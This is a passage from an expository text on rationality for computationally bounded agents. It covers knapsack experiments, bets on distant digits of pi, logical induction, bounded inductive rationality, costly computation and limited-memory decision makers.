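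Bossaerts and colleagues argue from the experiments that Savage's completeness axiom is implausible. Murawski and Bossaerts say that if an optimization problem is intractable, the preferences it represents are "effectively incomplete". The participants' failures do show that people don't always pick the set they value most, at least if their utility is the money they earn. A participant who submits a set worth 372 when one worth 375 is available has not maximized any utility that depends only on money and increases with it.

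The experiments show this without relying on NP-hardness. Twelve items have 4,096 subsets, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. Six items have 64, and five logical variables have 32 settings. Given a list of the 82 filled knapsacks in the ten-item instance, a person who spent three seconds on each could check them all in about four minutes. Participants failed because of limited memory, time, arithmetic or patience. Their failures on small problems make success on large ones very unlikely, but don't measure how human effort grows with problem size.

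A Bayesian who is not logically omniscient could fail in a similar way. Suppose a searcher thinks that items with a high ratio of value to weight are more likely to be in the best knapsack. She tries the sets she considers most probable, updates on the values she finds, and stops when another improvement seems unlikely. She begins with the greedy set, which is the solution if the instance is at level 0. The best set in the ten-item instance leaves out three of the four items with the highest ratios, so she gives it a low probability and may stop before she reaches it. Her success rate would fall as Sahni-k rises, just as the participants' did.

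The yes-or-no experiments don't rule out Bayesian reasoning either. Someone could estimate the best value by multiplying the weight limit by the average value per unit of weight. For the ten items, this gives 265 × 836/597, or about 371. If she knows that such estimates are usually within 20 of the truth, she can confidently answer "yes" for a target of 300 and "no" for 450, but she is nearly guessing at 376. She would make most of her mistakes when the target is close to the optimum, even though she never searches through combinations of items.

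As with belief reports, these examples are easy to construct because the analyst can choose the prior, and a different prior could explain a different search just as well. The comparison with random sampling does not narrow the choice much. It rules out an agent that draws knapsacks at random, which few people would have expected participants to do when the values and weights were on the screen.

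Some findings are harder to reconcile with a Bayesian account. A participant who remembers the best set from her first attempt can always submit it again and earn at least as much. The 31.2% who failed to repeat a correct solution must therefore have forgotten it or chosen badly. Participants were also reluctant to reconsider early items, so their results depended on where they started. Both findings are evidence against an agent with perfect memory, but not against one that updates correctly on the little it remembers.

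A Bayesian who saw many knapsack problems and their solutions would learn how often greedy packing fails and adjust her prior. In the experiments with 64 or 72 instances per person, accuracy did not change as the task went on, though participants became faster at the route and satisfiability problems. This is evidence against rapid improvement with practice, but weaker evidence against Bayesian learning, because participants learn little about their method from answering a question unless they find out whether the answer was right.

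An experimenter could test the Bayesian account more directly by asking participants during the search for their beliefs about each item and comparing these with their earlier forecasts of those beliefs. Another test, over many instances, is whether items that participants rated 70% likely to be in the best knapsack were in it about 70% of the time. Neither test can be done with clicks and final submissions, and market prices depend on many traders' cash, shares and willingness to trade as well as their beliefs.

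## A bet on a distant digit of pi

A patient participant in the knapsack experiments could have checked every set, but some arithmetical questions have definite answers that nobody will ever work out. Suppose an agent can choose between 60 cents for certain and a ticket that pays $1 if the binary digit of pi in position 10^100 is 1 and nothing if it is 0. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that Bayesian decision theory's only recommendation here is to calculate the digit and take the ticket if it is 1.

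Nobody can follow this advice. Record calculations of pi have reached a few hundred trillion digits, or roughly 10^14. Some formulas give a distant binary digit without computing the earlier ones, but the known formulas need at least about n steps to find the nth digit. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10^35 steps.

Savage described a difficulty with his own theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year with *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which opens with Savage's complaint. Some models account for the cost of computation directly, but the question here is which probability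 an agent should use if it can't compute the digit at all.

### Why one half is tempting

If the agent assigns probability p to the digit being 1, the ticket has an expected value of p dollars, so the agent should take the 60 cents unless p is above 0.6.

One half seems the natural probability to assign to a distant binary digit of pi being 1. Among the digits computed so far, 0 and 1 are about equally common, and nobody has found a quick way to predict distant digits. This is good evidence for one half, but not proof. Oesterheld and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. Mathematicians have not even proved that half of all the binary digits of pi are 1s.

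Under the usual axioms, however, one half is wrong, because "The digit is 1" must get a probability of 0 or 1, like the claim about the thousands digit of 7,919 × 6,841. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a true arithmetical statement follows from any other statement, so if the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

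Only a bookmaker who knew the digit could deliberately exploit an agent that assigns a probability of one half to each value, and nobody knows the digit. By contrast, an agent that assigns 0.55 to both "the digit is 1" and "the digit is 0" will pay $1.10 for two tickets, one on each claim, and exactly one of them will pay $1. Anyone who knows that a digit has only one value can take 10 cents from this agent without computing anything. A theory for bounded agents should rule out the second agent's beliefs but allow the first's.

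### Letting thought change a probability

The British statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. He later wrote of "evolving" or "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thought alone. A chess player may think White has a 60% chance of winning from a position, then raise this to 90% after ten minutes of analysis, without learning anything new about the board or the rules. Likewise, an agent's probability for a claim about a digit of pi can be one half before a calculation and 1 after it. Good's idea describes how people think, but it doesn't determine how much ten minutes of analysis should change a belief.

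The usual probability axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. Hacking weakened them to require this only when the agent knows that the statement is a logical truth. Similarly, the agent has to consider B at least as probable as A only once it knows that A implies B. Learning a logical fact can then change the agent's beliefs, just as an observation can.

The argument from sure losses weakens in the same way. It now rules out only bets that lose in every case the agent considers possible, rather than in every case that really is possible. An agent that can't compute the digit may therefore use a probability of one half, but an agent that knows a digit can't be both 0 and 1 may not give each a probability of 0.55.

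Hacking's axioms also permit an agent to give "the digit is 1" a probability of 0.99 and take the ticket, as long as it gives "the digit is 0" a probability of 0.01. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the axioms leaves open how to assign probabilities before a proof arrives. This gap is the main weakness of Hacking's proposal. Standard Bayesian theory is just as permissive about priors for coins, but observations can correct a bad prior about a coin. An agent that will never compute the digit needs some other reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.99.

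Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* connected the problem with a puzzle about science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. When Einstein showed that general relativity explained the extra shift, physicists counted it as strong evidence for his theory. Yet if an agent already gives the evidence E a probability of 1, then P(H | E) = P(H), so conditioning on E does not change the probability of the hypothesis H.

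Garber's solution is that physicists learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the shift. He treats this fact as a statement with a probability of its own. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.2. Before doing the derivation, she thinks that it has an 80% chance of succeeding if the theory is true and a 10% chance if the theory is false. When it succeeds, Bayes' rule gives

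0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24,

so her probability for the theory rises to about 67%. The philosopher Ellery Eells found flaws in Garber's argument, but the calculation shows how an agent could apply Bayes' rule to the result of a computation.

### Worlds that could not exist

The physicist could update because she thought the derivation could fail. Its success was already mathematically determined, so she was giving positive probability to a state of affairs that could not exist. Philosophers call such states impossible worlds. An agent that assigns probability one half to the digit being 1 considers two worlds, one in which it is 1 and one in which it is 0. One of them is impossible, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent that considered every ranking of the filled knapsacks equally likely was also giving positive probability to impossible worlds.

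Once the prior includes impossible worlds, conditioning works as usual. The agent carries out a computation, removes the worlds inconsistent with the result, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Choosing which impossible worlds to include is the difficult part.

Take three statements: A, "A implies B", and B. There are eight ways to label them true or false. Four of these obey the truth table for "implies", according to which "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The other four break it. Suppose the agent computes that A is true and that "A implies B" is true. Its new belief in B depends on the prior:

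| Prior over the eight worlds | Belief in B after the computation |
|---|---|
| 1/4 for each world that obeys the truth table | 1 |
| 1/8 for every world | 0.5 |
| 0.2 for each world that obeys it, 0.05 for each that doesn't | 0.8 |

An agent that gives all eight worlds equal probability is still undecided about the conclusion after learning both premises. With a prior like this, the agent never learns anything about one computation's result from another's, so it may as well not condition.

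Garber's agent draws the right conclusion because it excludes every violation of the truth tables. Excluding them is easy with three statements, but a hundred basic statements have 2^100 combinations of truth values. To check whether any combination fits what it has learned, the agent must solve a satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The agent therefore still needs a great deal of computing power, even though it does not need to know all of mathematics.

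The third prior allows for some error, but it can cost the agent money. After learning both premises, the agent will sell for 80 cents a ticket that pays $1 if B is true. Anyone who takes the one remaining step can buy the ticket and gain 20 cents for certain. In general, each impossible world the agent includes may give a sure profit to an opponent who can rule it out, and excluding a world takes computation.

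Logicians who study knowledge without probabilities face the same choice. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes it as finding the right balance between idealization and the logical abilities of the agents in the model, and extends the problem to ignorance. Among other principles, it examines the idea that an agent ignorant of a statement is also ignorant of every logically equivalent one. A realistic model has to distinguish between equivalent statements. Suppose the digit in position 10^100 is 1. Then "the digit is 1" and "1 + 1 = 2" are equivalent within arithmetic, so under this principle anyone who doesn't know the digit wouldn't know that 1 + 1 = 2 either.

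### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues don't try to choose a list of impossible worlds. They require only that an opponent with limited computing power can't make unlimited money from the agent's beliefs. They treat those beliefs as prices in a market that works as follows:

1. On day n, the market sets a price between 0 and $1 for a share in each sentence of a formal language, such as "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
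2. A slow deductive process adds theorems to a public list. It could be a community of mathematicians who publish proofs that a computer has checked.
3. Traders see the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. A trader has a limited time to work out its strategy each day, and this time grows at most as a polynomial in n.
4. The value of a trader's shares is uncertain until proofs arrive. The accounts therefore consider every assignment of true and false that obeys the truth tables and agrees with the theorems published so far. Each such assignment gives a plausible value for the trader's cash and shares.

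A trader exploits the market if these plausible values have a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit form a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the market always sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9 and could plausibly lose all of it. From day 10, every share is worth $1. After 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead, and its gains will keep growing, though it never risked more than $4.50. These prices therefore don't form a logical inductor.

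By the usual argument from sure losses, an agent is irrational if it loses even a cent to a bookmaker who knows more mathematics. The logical induction criterion allows a trader whose program happens to contain a distant digit of pi to profit from it, as long as the profit is bounded. Restricting traders to polynomial time is convenient, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the theory, says it is not crucial to the definition. Allowing traders less time gives a less capable inductor that runs faster.

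Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices for any deductive process. Roughly, for any given trader, there are prices at which it can't profit by trading. The algorithm combines the traders' strategies into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and searches for prices that leave this large trader with almost nothing to gain.

Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices, because a sentence can refer to its own price. Let S be the sentence "The price of S is below 50 cents". At 49 cents S is true, so traders want to buy it, and at 50 cents it is false, so they want to sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. With continuous orders, a trader that buys at one price and sells at a slightly higher one does neither at some price in between.

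### What the prices learn

The guarantees all have the same kind of proof. If prices never reflected some pattern, a trader could keep profiting from it, which the definition rules out.

Every price eventually converges. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. The final prices are also coherent. They give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence the theory refutes, and they obey the probability axioms on sentences it leaves undecided.

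This alone would not help a bounded agent, because a program that gave everything a probability of 0 until it found a proof would also reach 1 for every theorem. Logical inductors can also give a sentence a high probability before finding a proof of it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and running it on input n takes an enormous time. The sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still quick to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the run would take. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

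The digits of pi illustrate what happens when traders can find no such pattern. An example is the sequence of sentences "the decimal digit of pi in position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in full. If no trader can pick out in advance an infinite subset of these sentences that are true more or less often than 10% of the time, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy whenever this happened and gain 2 cents per share on average. Under a similar assumption, the price for binary digits approaches 50 cents.

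The positions have to grow this fast because traders see the market's prices without having to compute them, and the market may compute for much longer than the traders do. If the market could work out the digits, traders could read them from its prices.

A probability of one half can be reasonable even when the share of sentences that turn out to be true is far from one half. Garrabrant and colleagues construct groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences, where every sentence in a group is the claim that the same distant digit of pi is even. When a group is complete, it contains about 90% of the sentences so far. At least about 90% of the sentences so far are therefore true after a group with an even digit, and at most about 10% after a group with an odd digit. An agent that gave each sentence a probability of one half may have had no better option, since it could not predict the digits.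 Logical inductors are calibrated when the share of true sentences converges, but in a case like this they are guaranteed only to come close to calibration repeatedly.

### What no finite day guarantees

All these results describe what happens in the long run. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the price of the nth sentence on day n stays within it, but the theorems don't identify that day. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. A market could therefore price "the digit in position 10^100 is 1" at 99 cents for its first billion days and still meet the definition. An agent that had to choose during that time would take the ticket instead of the 60 cents.

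The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", acknowledge that its known convergence bounds are poor, and note that it doesn't select which questions to work on. An agent with an hour to consider one digit or one knapsack problem can't direct the market's computation towards it.

A logical inductor doesn't change its beliefs by conditioning either. Its prices on a given day may be incoherent, in which case the agent has no probability measure to condition. The next day's prices come from a new search that includes more traders, and they can change even if nobody has proved a relevant theorem. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues starts by pricing most sentences at 0 and later raises many of those prices, whereas Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of 0.

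Logical inductors keep some features of Bayesian updating. Dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ gives a conditional price for φ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the list of theorems with ψ added. But if someone proves ψ tomorrow, the new price of φ doesn't have to equal today's conditional price. In the long run, a logical inductor's current price for a sentence also approaches its expected later price, much as a Bayesian's current belief equals its expected later belief.

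No computable method, including logical induction, can have every desirable property. An agent could reasonably become certain of a general claim as it sees more and more instances and no exceptions. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable process can approximate beliefs that do this, remain weakly coherent and avoid certainty without proof. A logical inductor lacks the first of these properties. It comes to expect the program to output 0, 1 or 2 on each new input, but may never become certain that it always will. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents further results on the limits of computable inductive logics.

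### Hypotheses that promise rewards

The agent with the ticket has to choose an option as well as estimate a probability. If it uses a logical inductor's prices to calculate expected payoffs, it needs to know what would happen if it took an option that it is almost sure not to take. Traders can hardly profit from correcting a wrong belief about an option the agent never tries, so the wrong belief can persist. Having the agent occasionally choose at random solves this problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require randomness.

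The theory starts from decisions instead of sentences. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one, and states an estimate of the reward it will receive, which is between 0 and 1. The theory never refers to the rewards the other options would have given, and the agent cares only about the current round.

The agent learns from hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent has to consider a fixed collection of them, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

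- **No overestimation.** The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If αₜ is the estimate in round t and rₜ the reward, the average of αₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must have a limit of at most 0, or eventually stay below every positive number.
- **Coverage.** Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must then test it by following its recommendation in some rounds, and keep a record of the rewards minus the promises in those tests. The record must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

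The agent may therefore ignore a hypothesis that promises a high reward only if repeated tests keep showing that the reward falls short of the promise. It can't avoid this requirement by setting its own estimates very high, because it would then overestimate its rewards.

Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a sequence of bets on pi. In round t, the agent can take either the value of the binary digit in position 2^t or a known sure payment xₜ. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly xₜ. The payment always equals this promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least xₜ.

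Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits in the test rounds are 1 half the time, each test adds 0.01 on average to the hypothesis's record, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often too. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the long run the agent's estimates must be at least the larger of 0.5 and xₜ. Because the agent must not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do so only by taking the digit when xₜ is below 0.5 and the sure payment when xₜ is above 0.5, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

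Suppose the sure payment xₜ alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. Always taking it earns an average of 0.5 per round, and so does always betting on the digit. The agent must learn to take the sure payment when it is 0.6 and bet on the digit when it is 0.4, which earns an average of 0.55. If the sure payment is always 0.6, as in the original bet, the agent must learn to take it almost every time.

The agent can never stop testing a hypothesis under which it should bet on the digit and expect 0.9, but the tests can be rare. If it tests the hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it runs 20 tests in the first million rounds. When the sure payment is 0.6, each test costs 0.1 on average, for a total of about 2 out of a possible 600,000.

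### An offer that depends on the agent's choice

Logical omniscience can be contradictory as well as impractical. In Oesterheld and colleagues' Simplified Adversarial Offer, a program chooses between two options. The safe option pays 0.5. The other option pays 1 if the program chooses the safe option in this problem, and 0 if it doesn't.

A deterministic program that knows every logical consequence of its own code knows which option it will choose. If it will choose the safe option, it knows that the other option is worth 1, so it should choose that instead. If it will choose the other option, it knows that option is worth 0, so it should choose the safe one. Either way, the best option is the one it knows it won't choose, so no program can both have this knowledge and choose the best option.

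A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids the contradiction because it learns only from rewards it receives. Whenever it chooses the adversarial option, it gets 0. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.5 and earn that much on average. To do this, it must choose the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A rival hypothesis recommends the adversarial option and predicts a reward of 1, so its record falls by 1 in every test. If the tests again come in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, 20 tests in a million rounds reduce the agent's average reward from 0.5 to 0.49999.

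The agent keeps passing up an option worth 1, but no deterministic agent could collect that money, because the option is worth 1 only while the agent passes it up. Theories that compare an agent's rewards with what other options would have paid assign it a regret of 0.5 in each of these rounds. A deterministic agent can't achieve what these theories require here, which is a good reason for leaving unchosen payoffs out of the standard.

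### Computing power and slow learning

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round the hypotheses bid for control, and no hypothesis may bid more than it has. The highest bidder chooses the agent's option, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, so one with a bad record can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The allowances shrink over time, which keeps the agent's average overestimate close to 0.

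The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend a different option and predict a higher reward for it. The agent would never follow that recommendation and so could never test the hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the extra time can be very small.

The number of rounds can be a more serious obstacle. Their example of a suitable allowance is 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Suppose every round offers a sure 0.5 or a sure 0.6. Hypothesis 1 recommends and promises the 0.5, hypothesis 10 recommends and promises the 0.6, and the others promise nothing. Hypothesis 10 can't win until its savings exceed 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds with this allowance. At a billion rounds per second, the agent would take the smaller payment for about 90,000 years, and every theorem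 would still hold. A designer can put sensible hypotheses near the top of the list, but an infinite list will always have some good ones far down.

The theory's recommendation for the bet on pi therefore depends on whether the agent faces the bet once or many times. Over a long sequence, an agent that can't predict the digits must learn to prefer 60 cents to the ticket. For one bet on the digit in position 10^100, the theory allows either choice. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agent need not bet at even odds from the start, and that no theory could in practice give people the odds at which to bet on an unproved conjecture.

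### Facing one knapsack once

Both theories suit an agent that faces a new knapsack problem every day. Suppose its reward is the value it packs divided by the total value of the items. A hypothesis can run the greedy method, recommend the resulting set, and predict the exact reward for packing it. This prediction will always be correct, so the agent must eventually earn at least as much on average as the greedy method does. The same is true of every other packing method fast enough to be among the hypotheses.

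This guarantee doesn't help a hiker who packs only once, because the agent may pack its first billion knapsacks badly. But she doesn't need it, because she can run several methods, add up the value of the items each one packs, and keep the best result. The method that rounds values comes within 1% of the optimum on every knapsack, including her first.

She has no such check if she holds a security on one item and wants to know whether it belongs in the best knapsack. She could look for similar cases, but the item resembles different items in different ways. In the ten-item instance, item 8 has the highest value but only the eighth-highest value per unit of weight. Suppose that the most valuable item belongs in 70% of best knapsacks, and the item with the eighth-highest ratio in 20%. She could base her bet on either figure. She could also restrict the comparison to items with both features,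 then to knapsacks with the same weight limit and the same weights for the other items, until her own knapsack is the only case left. A logical inductor would eventually learn which features matter, but only after many knapsacks.

Standard Bayesian theory doesn't guarantee success in a single case either. A coherent person can be 99% sure that a fair coin will land heads and lose the bet. But coherence restricts a Bayesian's beliefs at every moment, while the two newer theories can allow any beliefs or choices on a given day. In return, a bounded agent can meet their standards without already knowing the answer to every arithmetical question.

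The hiker can get a guarantee after a limited number of cases if she assumes more about where her knapsacks come from. Suppose one source produces them independently at random, and she knows the solutions to 200 earlier ones. The share of those solutions that included the most valuable item is then within about 10 percentage points of the true share, with at least 95% probability. She can reasonably use that share for the next knapsack before she looks at its other features. Without some assumption of this kind, she might learn nothing about the next knapsack from the 200 solved ones. Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality don't assume that problems arrive at random, which is why they apply to digits of pi and to opponents who react to the agent.

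## Agents that pay for computation or have limited memory

Savage complained that computing a remote digit of pi could cost more than the prize for betting on it correctly. An agent that takes this cost into account has to decide how much to compute as well as how to bet. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) reviews two ways to model such an agent. One charges the agent for computation, which leaves Bayes' rule almost intact. The other gives it a fixed amount of memory, so it has to represent its beliefs with a few memory states.

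### A bet on whether a number is prime

In their main example, the agent receives a whole number and says whether it is prime. A right answer wins $1,000 and a wrong one loses $1,000. The agent can also pass, which earns $1.

In the first model, the agent chooses an algorithm instead of an answer. Every algorithm has a complexity, which can stand for its running time, the memory it uses, or how hard it is to think of. The agent picks the algorithm M with the highest value of

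Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)).

Here t is the agent's input (the number), s is the state, O is the algorithm's answer, C is its complexity, and u is the utility. The sum runs over all states and inputs.

A logically omniscient agent asked whether a number is prime would choose a one-line program that prints the right answer. Halpern and colleagues avoid this by letting the state determine whether the number is prime, what the algorithm answers and how long it takes. The agent can therefore give positive probability to a state in which 91 is prime. Such states are the impossible worlds that philosophers used for the digit of pi.

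Their formal version sets a deadline of 2^20 steps. A right answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but an algorithm that misses the deadline loses 10, so a late right answer is worth 0 overall. If an algorithm always answers correctly but finishes in time only with probability f, its expected value is 10f, and the agent should prefer it to passing at once when f is above 10%.

The original bet is more informative if the agent is charged for each step of computation. Suppose a computer draws the number at random from those below 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion). Only about 3.7% of these are prime, so an agent that says "not prime" without examining the number earns $925 on average. Halpern and colleagues expect many agents to pass on all but simple numbers. But an agent that maximizes expected money should pass only if its probability for "prime" is between 49.95% and 50.05%. Passing makes more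 sense for an agent that dislikes risk or suspects that the questioner picked a hard number.

The agent can improve on $925 by looking for factors. Every number in this range that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than about a million, so dividing by the 82,025 primes up to that point always settles the question. If each division costs 1 cent, the options compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Average cost | Average earnings after cost |
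|---|---|---|
| Pass | $0 | $1 |
| Say "not prime" at once | $0 | $925 |
| Divide by every prime up to about a million | $35 | $965 |
| Divide by primes up to about 300,000, then say "prime" | $13 | $979 |

The average costs are low because most numbers have a small factor, and the agent stops when it finds one. The last method is best because later divisions rarely find a factor. When the agent would otherwise say "prime", finding a factor turns a loss of $1,000 into a gain of $1,000. Near 300,000, the chance that the next division finds a factor has fallen to about 1 in 200,000, so the division is worth about 1 cent, which is what it costs. The agent stops there and says "prime", although it is only about 90% sure.

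The agent applies Bayes' rule to the results of its own arithmetic. Its belief that the number is prime rises from 3.7% to 50% after about 280 divisions that find no factor, and to 90% after about 26,000.

The best method depends on where the number comes from. Suppose the questioner tosses a coin to choose between a prime close to 2^40 and a product of two primes close to a million. A guess is then worth nothing on average. The full test costs about $800 at 1 cent per division, and the agent should run it at that price but pass at 2 cents.

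### What a further computation is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much an agent's expected utility rises when it can act on that information. The same measure works for a computation, but an agent can make poor choices by applying it one step at a time.

In the bet on a random number, the agent starts out ready to say "not prime". Dividing by 2 cannot change that answer. If 2 is a factor, the number isn't prime, and if 2 isn't a factor, the probability that the number is prime rises only to 7.5%. Even the first 280 or so divisions together cannot change the answer. An agent that asked only whether the next division was worth a cent would therefore never start, and would miss the $54 that the best method adds. To avoid this, the agent has to evaluate whole plans of computation, which far outnumber the possible next steps.

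The standard measure also has to change to put a value on help with a computation. Halpern and colleagues imagine a secret worth $1 million in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits gives the agent no information about the secret, so the standard measure assigns them no value. But if the agent has time to try only about a million combinations, its chance of opening the safe without help is about one in a million, and the attempt is worth about $1. With the first 20 digits, only about a million combinations remain, and it can try them all. The digits are therefore worth almost $1 million. By the same reasoning, a faster algorithm or a more powerful computer can be worth paying for.

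### Stopping before the evidence runs out

An agent may also lose utility each time it takes in evidence. Halpern and colleagues consider an agent that guesses which of two states is true. It gains 1 unit of utility for a right guess and loses a small amount for each signal it reads.

A security from the earlier example gives good signals with probability 0.7 if it will pay and 0.3 if it won't. If reading a signal costs 0.05, the agent should stop as soon as one kind of signal leads the other by two. It then reads 3.4 signals on average and ends up 84% sure. Waiting for a lead of three would make it 93% sure, but it would need three more signals on average, which would cost more than the added accuracy is worth.

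An agent that stops like this can look biased. Suppose one agent has already seen a good signal and another a bad one, and the next four signals available to both are good, bad, bad and bad. After the first of these, the first agent has seen two more good signals than bad, so it stops and concludes that the security will pay. The second agent has seen one of each, so it keeps reading. The next two signals are bad, and it concludes that the security won't pay. The new signals moved their beliefs further apart, although both agents updated correctly on everything they read. Halpern and colleagues use this to explain belief polarization and people's tendency to give first impressions too much weight.

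### Beliefs as a few memory states

The economist Andrea Wilson studied an agent that can read every signal without penalty but can't remember them all. The agent is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as signals arrive. The world is either good or bad and never changes. In each round, there is a small chance that the agent must stop and decide which it is.

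An agent with unlimited memory would count how often each signal had occurred. As Halpern and colleagues summarise her result, the best automaton instead has its memory states in a line, from "almost certainly good" to "almost certainly bad". It changes state only when it receives the strongest signal for good or for bad, and it rarely leaves either end of the line once it gets there.

An agent with limited memory can do better by ignoring weak evidence, because a weak signal takes up as much of the memory as a strong one. Suppose there are four signals, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in a good world and the reverse in a bad one. If the automaton moves one step on every signal, it moves in the right direction 7/3 times as often as in the wrong one. If it moves only on the first and last signals, the ratio is 4. With five memory states and ends that are hard to leave, the long-run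 odds of being at the right end rather than the wrong one are this ratio to the fourth power. The automaton therefore makes the wrong decision about 3.3% of the time if it uses every signal, but only about 0.4% of the time if it ignores the two weaker ones.

Making the ends hard to leave also reduces errors. If the selective automaton left them as easily as any other state, its error rate would be about 3.8%. But hard-to-leave ends make some mistakes very slow to correct. An automaton that leaves an end on only one in a hundred opposing signals stays at the wrong end for 250 rounds on average.

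This agent has only five possible beliefs, one for each memory state. If both worlds were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the world is good at about 99.6%, 94%, 50%, 6% and 0.4% in these states. But the agent doesn't update by Bayes' rule from one signal to the next. Its final belief depends on the order of the signals, which wouldn't matter if it had unlimited memory.

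Halpern and colleagues also study a world that switches between good and bad with probability 0.001 per round. In each round the agent can play safe or take a risk. Playing safe has a payoff of 0 and produces no signal. Taking a risk has a payoff of 1 in a good world and −1 in a bad one, and produces one of the same four signals. Even an agent that always knew the state of the world could average only 0.5, because the world is bad half the time. An automaton with five memory states averages more than 0.4, and one with two averages more than 0.15. The automaton must be able to leave its extreme states easily, because evidence from before a switch is misleading. The researchers prove that such automata approach the best possible average as their memory grows, provided that the world changes rarely enough. So in some settings an agent can lose little by replacing its probabilities with a few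 memory states.

### Consistent choices and good choices

An agent could instead keep expected utility and give up complicated preferences. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks which utility functions an agent can maximize exactly in polynomial time. The agent makes n choices at once, such as which lottery to take for each of n assets. No choice restricts the others, but the agent's utility may depend on all the results together. With two options for each asset, the length of the menu's description is proportional to n, but there are 2^n ways to choose.

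Camara's first theorem covers agents that don't care which asset produces which payoff. If P ≠ NP, such an agent can maximize expected utility in polynomial time on every menu only if its utility is a sum with one term for each asset:

u(x₁, …, x_n) = v(x₁) + … + v(x_n).

An agent with this utility can consider each asset separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. This restriction on utility is severe, because an investor who cares only about total income satisfies it only if she is indifferent to risk.

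One of Camara's examples shows why interactions between choices are a problem. A diner can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. He has one ticket for an apple and one for an orange, and he chooses whether each wins on heads or tails of the same coin toss. If he picks heads for one and tails for the other, he is certain to eat. But if he considers each ticket separately, heads and tails look equally good, so he may pick the same side for both and get no fruit half the time.

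With many tickets, choosing a good combination can mean solving a hard logical problem. Suppose a random draw selects one condition from a list that includes "a or b" and "not a or c". For each variable, the diner chooses either a "true" ticket, which wins if making the variable true satisfies the selected condition, or a "false" ticket, which wins if making it false does. He eats if at least one ticket wins, so his chance of eating is the share of conditions that his choices satisfy. Finding the choices that satisfy the most conditions is NP-hard, even when every condition mentions only two variables. Camara constructs similar menus for every utility function that treats the assets alike but isn't a sum.

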